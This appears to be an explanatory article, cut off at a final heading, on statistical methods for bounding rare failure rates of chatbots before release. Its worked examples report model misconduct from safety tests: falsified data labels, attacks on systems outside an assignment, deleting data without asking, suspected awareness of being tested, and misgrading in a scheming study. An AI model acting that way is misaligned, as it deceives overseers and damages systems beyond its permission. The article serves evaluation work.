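# Estimating rare failure rates of conversational AI before release

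## What is a violation rate, and why can a small one matter?

A conversational AI model, such as one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, replies to text messages with text. Its developer sets rules for those replies, such as giving no instructions for making chemical weapons and making no false claims about what the model has just done. Before release, the developer tests how well the replies follow these rules, and a large test can include a million conversations. After release, the same model may answer billions of messages a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen many times in use. Estimating how often it will happen is a statistical problem, similar to judging a large batch of factory goods from a small sample.

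### Violations, judges and units

A violation is a response that a fixed judging procedure labels as breaking a stated rule. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a very simple judge for one measure in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They asked several models about making dangerous chemicals and counted an answer as useful instructions if it contained a certain keyword. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model as the judge. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models, from harassment to deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed a grading instruction for each kind in advance, and GPT-5 Thinking applied it to the last response in a conversation. They used the same instructions on test responses and on real ones after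 release, because a change of judge could look like a change in the model.

The violation rate is the share of responses that are violations. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 Thinking in real use and found about 110 violations per 100,000 responses for sexual content, 63 for harassment and 4 for self-harm.

The unit in those figures, "per 100,000 responses", matters because a rate per conversation or per user can be very different. Suppose a model gives a million responses in 100,000 conversations of ten responses each, and ten of the responses are violations. The rate per response is 1 in 100,000. If the ten violations fall in ten different conversations, 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a violation. If they all fall in a single conversation, in which a user keeps repeating one request, only 1 conversation in 100,000 does. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how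 the violations are distributed across conversations.

The rate per user also depends on how much people use the system. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or about 1,340 a year. If each response had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being a violation, a user who sent the average number of messages would have a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one violation in a year. Clustering would lower this figure, because the same number of violations would fall on fewer people.

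The unit also affects how a tester should draw the sample. Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly, so a conversation with fifty messages was fifty times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one. Chatterji and colleagues, who studied topics of use, drew conversations first and then one message from each. The two designs can give different rates for the same model. For example, half of all conversations might have one response and no violations, while the other half have 99 responses each, with violations in 1 of every 1,000 responses. Drawing by message would then give a rate of 0.99 per 1,000, and drawing by conversation would give 0.5.

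### Which prompt arrives, and which response the model samples

Chatterji and colleagues describe a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over possible next words (strictly, over tokens, which are often fragments of words). To produce a reply, the system draws a word from that distribution, adds it to the string and repeats. The same prompt (the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message) can therefore lead to different replies, and one of them may be a violation even if nearly all the others are fine.

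Chance therefore affects both which prompt arrives and which response the model samples. The deployment distribution, $D$, is the mix of conversations that the released model will receive. The per-prompt failure probability, $p(x)$, is the chance that a fixed prompt $x$ yields a violation. The direct way to measure $p(x)$ is to sample many responses to the same prompt and take the share that are violations. Jones and colleagues, who call it the "elicitation probability", found that it is small but non-zero, below 1 in 100, for many prompts. This was true even of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A model that refuses a jailbreak on most attempts can still give usable instructions on some.

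The violation rate $p$ is the average of the per-prompt failure probability over the deployment distribution:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the share of all prompts that are $x$. A prompt adds more to the average if it is common or often leads to a failure.

Suppose, for example, that 99% of prompts are about harmless subjects and never produce a violation. Another 0.99% touch on a sensitive subject and produce a violation 1 time in 100,000. The remaining 0.01% are jailbreaks, which produce one 1 time in 100. The sensitive prompts contribute about 0.1 per million to the violation rate and the jailbreaks contribute 1 per million, for a total of about 1.1 per million. Jailbreaks therefore account for about nine-tenths of the violations, although they are only one prompt in 10,000. If they doubled to 0.02% of traffic, the violation rate would nearly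 double, to 2.1 per million, without any change to the model, because the rate always depends on both the model and the mix of prompts it receives.

### Estimating the rate by counting

In practice, the formula can't be calculated directly because no one can list every prompt with its failure probability. Plain Monte Carlo is the simplest way to estimate the violation rate instead. The tester draws a prompt at random from the deployment distribution, samples one response from the model, and has the judge label it. After repeating this $N$ times, the tester divides the number of violations by $N$.

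One response per prompt is enough to estimate the average violation rate over all prompts, though it is poor evidence about that prompt's own failure probability. Each draw of a prompt and its response has a chance of exactly $p$ of ending in a violation, so the number of violations in $N$ draws follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a heavily biased coin. Williams and colleagues use this model for their counts. Their sample of real GPT-5.4 use held roughly 700,000 responses. At the rate they measured for extremist content, 4.6 per 100,000, a sample of that size contains about 32 violations. At a rate of 1 in ten million, it would contain 0.07 on average, which nearly always means none. The sample size needed therefore depends on how rare the failure is.

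The comparison with a coin holds only if the draws are independent and come from the deployment distribution. The second condition means that a type of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 real messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up at every draw. A set of prompts chosen for their difficulty doesn't meet this condition. OpenAI has a test set of real prompts that drew bad responses from earlier models, and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses 6.7% of the time on its sexual-content portion. The rate measured in ordinary use was 0.11%, about sixty times lower. Such a set is useful for comparing models on difficult prompts, but the share of failures on it doesn't estimate the violation rate.

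Draws are independent if the outcome of one does not change the chances for the next. Ten messages from one conversation are not independent. A user who asks for forbidden material in the third message is quite likely to ask again in the fourth, so the ten messages carry less information about the whole population than ten messages from ten unrelated users.

### From a rate to a number of failures

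The most recent exact message count for a large chatbot comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who reported 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans, averaged over the week ending 26 June 2025. OpenAI's latest official daily figure is "more than 2.5 billion", according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*. Today's volume is almost certainly higher. In Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, OpenAI's Adam Fry says that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, compared with 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. At 26 messages per user per week, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day. Even that may be low, since OpenAI found in a sample of newer accounts that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. The calculations here use the published 2,627 million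 and assume one response per message, so they probably understate the numbers.

The expected number of violations among $n$ responses is $n$ times the violation rate $p$. At a rate of one in a million, 2,627 million responses a day contain 2,627 violations on average. At one in ten million, they contain about 263 a day, or roughly 96,000 a year.

The chance of at least one violation needs a further step. A single response avoids being a violation with probability $1 - p$. If the responses are independent, all $n$ of them avoid it with probability $(1 - p)^n$, so the chance of at least one violation is

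$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

When $p$ is small, this is approximately $1 - e^{-np}$, which depends only on the expected number of violations, $np$. An expected number of 1 gives a 63% chance of at least one violation, and an expected number of 3 gives 95%. The table applies both formulas to a day of ChatGPT use and to a test of a million responses.

| Violation rate | Expected violations per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a test of a million |
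|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 26,270 | practically 100% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,627 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 263 | practically 100% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.6 | 93% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.26 | 23% | 0.01% |

The row for one in ten million shows the difficulty most clearly. A developer who tests a million responses has about a 90% chance of seeing no violations, yet the released model will produce hundreds every day. Williams and colleagues give a similar example of their method's limits, noting that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, that its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that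 rate, a violation would occur about 13,000 times a day.

Whether such numbers matter depends on which rule the responses break. Few people would hold back a release over 263 slightly rude replies among 2.6 billion. Jones and colleagues are concerned with more serious failures, such as working instructions for a dangerous substance, where even one could be catastrophic. For these failures, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which grows with both time and traffic. At a violation rate of one in 10 billion, that chance is 23% for a single day and above 99.9% for a month. An individual user's chance of encountering a violation is much lower. At a rate of one in 10 million, someone who sends 26 messages a week has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of encountering one in a year.

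### The rate, the count, the chance of any failure and the worst prompt

The violation rate is easily confused with other measures of how often a model fails, such as the expected number of violations, which depends on message volume as well as on the model. A model with a violation rate of 1 in 100,000 that answers a million messages a day produces an average of 10 violations a day. A model with a rate 100 times lower, 1 in 10 million, would produce an average of 263 a day at ChatGPT's volume.

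The chance of at least one failure behaves differently again, because it cannot rise above 100%. At 2,627 million responses a day, a model with a rate of one in a million and a model with a rate of one in ten million are both practically certain to fail on any given day, although one of them fails ten times as often. For frequent failures, then, this number is of little use in comparing models. Jones and colleagues define it, under the name "aggregate risk", for a particular set of prompts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, each with its own failure probability:

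$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

This averages to $1 - (1 - p)^n$ over all possible sets of $n$ independent prompts, so the two formulas agree.

The failure probability of the worst prompt is the largest $p(x)$ among the prompts in question, and it can be high even when the violation rate is tiny. Suppose two models both have a violation rate of one in a million. Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation on every prompt, while model B always produces a violation on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. At equal volume, the two have the same expected number of violations and the same chance of at least one, and plain Monte Carlo with one response per prompt could not tell them apart. But the worst prompt fails one time in a million for A and every time for B. Someone who learns B's bad prompt can produce a violation at will, whereas a thousand attempts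 with any prompt on A would have only a 0.1% chance of producing one. Unlike A, B also has a specific fault for the developer to find and repair.

Jones and colleagues call the highest failure probability among $n$ sampled prompts the "worst-query risk". It tends to rise with $n$, since a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually bad prompt, and they try to forecast that rise from small tests. They also track "behavior frequency", the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, behavior frequency is zero for model A and one in a million for model B. It differs from the violation rate because it leaves out violations from prompts below the threshold, which include all of model A's violations.

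## How many test conversations does it take to show that a failure is rare?

A test can contain no violations even when the true violation rate is above zero. At a rate of 1 in a million, a test of a million responses has a 37% chance of containing none. Statisticians therefore report such a result with an upper confidence limit, calculated so that it falls below the true rate in at most a stated share of repeated samples, usually 5%. The calculations here assume that each test conversation supplies one response, that the conversations are independent and come from the deployment distribution, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

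### A test with no violations

If the true violation rate is $p$, a test of $n$ independent responses contains no violations with probability $(1 - p)^n$. This probability falls as $p$ rises. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

At any higher rate, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty. The exact solution is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, but logarithms give a simpler one. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and $\ln(1 - p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so $-np \approx -3.0$ and

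$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). An older contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before imaging, caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. So 167 patients were far too few to show that the new agent was safer.

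Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications from new operations, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives a limit of 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. The difference soon becomes negligible as the sample grows. For 13,000 cases, the rule gives 3/13,000, and Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, put the exact limit at 2.9954/13,000.

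The 3 in the formula comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For 99% it becomes 4.6, and for 99.9%, 6.9. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes only 2.3 times as many responses, while a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct limit over many tests. It is not the probability that this model's rate lies below the limit, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test.

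### A test with a few violations

A common textbook method calculates the upper confidence limit by adding a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate. When there are no violations in the test, the observed rate and the estimated error are both zero, so the limit is zero too. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper on clinical studies, warns that such approximate methods do not work when no adverse events occur.

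The Clopper–Pearson method avoids the problem by using the binomial distribution directly. If the test contains $k$ violations, the upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of containing $k$ or fewer:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1 - p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

When $k$ is zero, the sum has one term, $(1 - p_U)^n$, and the equation becomes the one from which the rule of three is derived. For rare violations in a large test, the limit is about $4.7/n$ after one violation, $6.3/n$ after two, $17/n$ after ten and $118/n$ after a hundred. The ratio of the limit to the observed rate therefore falls from about 4.7 after one violation to about 1.2 after a hundred.

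In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) used the same limit for a different failure of language models. They sampled several answers to each question in a set and counted the questions for which none was acceptable. They used that count to compute an upper limit on how often this would happen with new questions, then chose the smallest number of answers per question that kept the limit below the user's chosen level of risk.

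### Bounding a rate and measuring it

Showing that a rate is below some level takes far fewer responses than measuring it. The standard error of plain Monte Carlo is $\sqrt{p(1 - p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error, which for small $p$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1 - p)/n}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

The relative error depends on $np$, the expected number of violations in the test. A hundred violations give a relative error of 10%, whether they come from 100,000 responses or a billion. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test of OpenAI's o1 in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 artificial prompts. That is about 170 flags, which gives a relative error of about 8%.

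A relative error of 10% means that about two-thirds of repeated tests would give an estimate within 10% of the true rate. For 95% of tests to come that close, the tester would need about 384 violations instead of 100. The table uses the two-thirds standard.

| Violation rate $p$ | Responses needed to show the rate is below $p$, if none is a violation ($3/p$) | Responses needed to measure $p$ with a 10% relative error ($100/p$) | Relative error in a test of a million |
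|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 32% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 316% |

For the failure rate in the last row, a test of a million conversations will usually give an estimate of zero, and if a violation turns up, the estimate will be at least ten times too high.

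The smaller sample, $3/p$, is enough only if the test produces no violations. A model whose true rate is a tenth of $p$ still has a 26% chance of producing at least one violation in that many responses. After one violation, the developer needs $4.7/p$ responses in total to support the same limit, and so has to decide before testing how many violations to allow for.

Comparing two models' failure rates also requires samples large enough to contain failures. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model with public weights, to write a safer piece of code for checking secret tokens. They typically saw no failures in 2,000 responses from the model before training or in 2,000 from the model after it. The rule of three gives both versions the same upper limit on the failure rate, 0.15%, so these samples could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred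 thousand responses to tell the two rates apart by direct counting. In a wider set of 49 cases, all of which had produced failures in larger samples, 30 produced none in 1,024 responses.

### Upper limits for published results

Researchers trained a version of OpenAI's o4-mini not to scheme, meaning not to pursue hidden goals. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found no misgrading by this model in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on its misgrading rate is 0.107%, or about 1 in 935. A model that misgraded in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average would still have a 6% chance of showing no misgrading in 2,800 runs.

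OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety test report published with that model, gives a rate of 0.0% for destructive actions, service disruption, weakening security and circumventing restrictions. These tests simulated office work and left out the extra instructions that normally tell Astra when to ask for approval. The table doesn't include the number of runs, so a reader cannot calculate an upper limit. The limit would be 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000. Rounding could also hide a failure, since one in 2,500 runs is 0.04%, which would appear as 0.0%.

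Other results in the card include sample sizes. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and a monitor graded the severity of Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means a user would strongly object to the action, such as deleting data without asking, and a 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, counted how often Astra falsified data labels in a simulated research task. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment in simulated hacking exercises, after giving it instructions that ruled out internet access more explicitly.

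| Result | Failures | Runs or tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, misgrading | 0 | 2,800 | 0 | 0.107% |
| Astra, severity 4 | 0 | 54,218 | 0 | 0.0055% |
| Astra, severity 3 or above | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.083% |
| Astra, false labels | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Astra, false labels after a warning about harm | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0.015% |
| Astra, attacks outside its assignment | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 1.25% |

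Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs after a warning, which is strong evidence that the warning helped. At the unwarned rate of 0.17%, it would have produced about 34, and the chance of none would have been almost zero. Apollo nevertheless considered Astra's low rates weak evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra often reasoned that it was being tested.

Astra received 34 severity-3 flags, 53% fewer than the 73 that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. If the two counts are independent, a 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate runs from about 31% to 70% of Sol's. Astra was probably better, but the improvement could be much larger or smaller than half.

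These limits apply only to the conditions of each test. In one set of very difficult hacking problems, OpenAI planted an off-limits server that Astra could attack to cheat, and Astra never did. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. OpenAI's test would not have revealed that failure rate, however many clean runs it produced.

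### Bayesian estimates

An upper limit is not a best estimate, and neither is the observed rate of zero. A Bayesian analysis can supply one. It begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and uses the test results to update it. For rates, statisticians often choose a beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$). It represents roughly the same knowledge as having already seen $a$ violations in $a + b$ responses. After a test with $K$ violations in $N$ responses, the updated distribution is Beta($a + K$, $b + N - K$), and its average is

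$$\frac{K + a}{N + a + b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1/2, a common choice called the Jeffreys prior, the average is $(K + 1/2)/(N + 1)$. This smoothed estimate adds half a violation and one response to the data, so it is never zero. For a test of 2,800 responses with no violations, it is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600.

Another common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. It gives almost the same weight to the data, but its estimate for the clean test is about twice as high. The table also includes a prior based on experience, as if the developer had already seen one violation in 10,000 responses from a similar model.

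| Prior | Estimate after 0 violations in 2,800 | 95% chance that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.036% | 0.107% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.018% | 0.069% |
| Experience, Beta(1, 9,999) | 0.008% | 0.023% |

More testing without violations lowers all these estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys estimate because each is close to $a/N$ when $N$ is large. The two estimates get closer as violations accumulate. After 100 violations in 100,000 responses, they are 0.1010% and 0.1005%.

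Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is really uninformative when the count is zero. They point out that the uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, which few people would believe of a new medicine or of a chatbot about to be released. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average equal to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate was 0.022% and the 95% limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they kept the same average but varied the strength of the prior widely, the limit never exceeded 0.4%.

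They also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the rule-of-three limit was used as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was below 2%. With a rate of 1 in 14,000, estimated from expert opinion and the test record, the chance was 5.3%. The higher false-positive rate made the disorder seem less likely. A developer who used an upper limit for a safety monitor's false-alarm rate would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

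An experience-based prior can be wrong because the earlier cases may be a poor guide to the new one. In Apollo's label test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave false labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. A prior based on Sol's rate would have overestimated Astra's by a factor of about 200. Here the failure rate fell, but a narrow prior would be just as wrong about a rise, and a short test with no failures might not correct it.

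### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.

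*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why a regulator might set such a strict requirement. If a critical system failed catastrophically once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Developers who repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement can still face impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the records of a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the developers would need to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear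 first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining a language model after a failed test raises the same difficulty. Its responses to every prompt may have changed, so the earlier clean responses no longer count towards $n$.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

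Conversational AI is easier to test in one respect, because developers can run many copies at once without waiting for real users. Butler and Finelli allow a similar exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to 16 days. Thirty million test responses, enough to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10 million, equal only about 16 minutes of ChatGPT's traffic at the published 2,627 million messages a day. But a person or an automated system must judge every response, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

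The advantage disappears when even one failure would be unacceptable. To show that fewer than one violation is expected in the next $M$ responses, the developer must show that the rate is below $1/M$. This takes about $3M$ test responses with no violations, so the test must be about three times as large as the use it covers. For a single day of ChatGPT use, that is 7.9 billion responses.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one reply to this problem. It combines the test with other evidence, such as the way engineers built the system or how similar systems have performed, without requiring a complete prior. The assessor states only one belief, for example a probability $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some very low value $\varepsilon$. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with this belief. To test whether the rate is below a less strict limit $b$, it places probability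 $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the remaining $1 - \theta$ just above $b$. After $n$ clean responses, the probability that the rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1 - \varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1 - \varepsilon)^n + (1 - \theta)(1 - b)^n}$$

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in a million. About 830,000 clean responses are enough, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. If the developer is only 50% sure at the start, the number rises to 3.3 million, and at 10% it is 5.7 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, which needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini considered combining different kinds of evidence in 1993. They expected this to let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems required.

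## How does an acceptance plan turn a sample into a release decision?

An acceptance plan is a rule, fixed before the test, for deciding whether to release a model. It sets a sample size, $n$, and the largest number of violations allowed, $c$. For example, a developer might test 300,000 responses and release the model only if none is a violation.

### From telephone parts to international standards

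Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at AT&T's Bell Labs. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they used probability theory to stop defective deliveries at the lowest inspection cost. The method spread during the Second World War, when the US military applied it to ammunition. As NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains, untested bullets could have failed in battle, but testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

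*Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024) traces the later standards to inspection tables that the US Army issued in 1942 and 1943. The tables developed into Military Standard 105, which went through five editions between 1950 and 1989. The military cancelled it in 1995 and now recommends other standards, including ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, a civilian standard based on it. The international standard ISO 2859-1 has the same origin.

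In these standards, a lot is a batch of items that the buyer accepts or rejects as a whole. The acceptable quality level is a failure rate low enough that the plan should nearly always pass the lot, and the rejectable level is a rate high enough that the plan should nearly always fail it. A sample's failure rate can be higher or lower than the lot's, so the plan has two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of failing a lot at the acceptable level, which for a conversational model would delay a safe release. The consumer's risk is the chance of passing a lot at the rejectable level, which would expose users to an unsafe model.

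### A plan for a limit of 1 in 100,000

Suppose a developer sets the rejectable level at 1 violation in 100,000 responses and accepts a consumer's risk of 5%. A plan that allows no violations needs about 300,000 responses, by the rule of three. A model whose true rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, would pass this plan only about 74% of the time.

Allowing one violation raises the sample to about 474,000 responses, and the good model then passes about 92% of the time. The probability that a plan passes a model with true rate $p$ is

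$$L(p) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the probability of acceptance against $p$. The table gives points on the curves of four plans, all with a 5% consumer's risk at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

| True violation rate | None allowed in 300,000 | One allowed in 474,000 | Two allowed in 630,000 | Five allowed in 1.05 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
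| 1 in 10 million | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 55% | 75% | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

All four curves start near 100% for very safe models and cross at the limit, where each is at 5%. The curve for the plan that allows no violations falls early and gently. The others stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, so those plans separate good models from bad ones better. A perfect plan's curve would drop vertically at the limit, which would require an unlimited sample.

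The sum in the formula also defines the Clopper–Pearson limit, so a model passes one of these plans exactly when its 95% upper limit is no higher than 1 in 100,000. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equivalence. The plan adds a calculation of how often a good model will fail.

If the developer sets the acceptable level at 1 in a million and wants a producer's risk of at most 5%, the smallest suitable plan allows two violations in 630,000 responses. The required sample grows quickly as the acceptable level approaches the limit. With an acceptable level of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, the developer would need about 3.1 million responses and would allow 22 violations. The consumer's risk has less effect on the sample size. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive*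 (2025) uses a consumer's risk of 10%. At that risk, the plan that allows no violations would need 230,000 responses instead of 300,000.

Developers usually test for several kinds of violation at once, which makes plans that allow few or no violations much harder to pass. Suppose there are 20 kinds, each occurring independently at a rate of 1 in a million. If the plans allow no violations, the model would pass all 20 only 0.25% of the time. If they allow two of each kind, it would pass 59% of the time, and if they allow five, more than 98%. A developer who wants a very low limit for every kind therefore needs a test large enough for the plan to allow a few violations of each.

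### Stopping early

A developer who watches the results arrive will be tempted to extend a failing test, but doing so raises the consumer's risk. Suppose the first 300,000 responses contain one violation, so the model fails the strictest plan, which allows none. The developer extends the test to 474,000 responses, which allows one violation, and after a second violation extends it again to 630,000, which allows two. Each plan alone has a consumer's risk of 5%, but a model exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of the first two stages and a 9.4% chance of passing at one of the three.

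Extending a test is legitimate if the calculation allows for it from the start. Dodge's double sampling allows for a second stage. In one such plan, the developer tests 330,000 responses, passes the model if there are no violations and fails it if there are two or more. After exactly one violation, the developer tests another 223,000 and passes the model only if they are all clean. The consumer's risk is again 5%, and a model with a rate of 1 in a million passes 91% of the time. That is almost as often as under the single plan with one allowed violation, but testing such a model takes 383,000 responses on average instead of 474,000.

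The statistician Abraham Wald took this idea further during the Second World War with a test that can stop after any item. His sequential probability ratio test compares how well two rates explain the results so far. For rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the ratio after $n$ responses with $k$ violations is approximately

$$10^k\, e^{-0.000009\,n}$$

Each violation multiplies the ratio by ten, because a violation is ten times as likely under the higher rate. Every 100,000 clean responses lower the ratio by about 59%. With both risks set at 5%, the developer fails the model if the ratio reaches 19 and passes it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

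| Violations so far | Fail the model if the latest came within | Pass the model after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 327,000 responses |
| 1 | – | 583,000 responses |
| 2 | 185,000 responses | 839,000 responses |
| 3 | 440,000 responses | 1,095,000 responses |

On average, this test needs about 417,000 responses for a model with a rate of 1 in a million and about 248,000 for a model at the limit. The fixed plan with similar risks needs 630,000. The reduction is smaller for models between the two rates, and Wald's test has no maximum length, so a developer with a limited budget needs a rule for undecided cases. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) includes such a rule in a sequential test of single prompts. The system samples repeated responses to one prompt, classifies the prompt as feasible, infeasible or undecided, and answers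 the user only if the prompt is feasible. A release test could also protect users by treating "undecided" as a failure, although the developer might then have to hold back an acceptable model.

Wald's test is used to decide between two chosen rates. A confidence sequence instead gives a range for the true rate after every response, with, for example, a 95% probability that all the ranges contain the true rate. A developer can therefore check the range as often as they like and stop testing for any reason. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes one way to build such a sequence. The tester runs a sequential test of every possible rate at once, and the range consists of the rates that have not yet been rejected.

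Another method, from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), divides the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points, giving each later one a smaller share. It is simple and works for many kinds of measurement, but it suits rare failures badly because its margin of error allows for as much random variation as fair coin tosses have and shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 285 billion clean responses. A method built for rare failures needs far fewer. If the developer passes the model only when the results are at least 20 times as likely under a rate of 1 in a million as under the limit, then a model at the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the developer checks the results. This takes about 333,000 clean responses, 11% more than the fixed plan.

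Sequential methods can also use results from earlier models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts which benchmark questions a new model will answer correctly and uses them to choose which questions to ask. Poor predictions make the test less efficient, but the confidence sequence remains valid.

### What is the lot?

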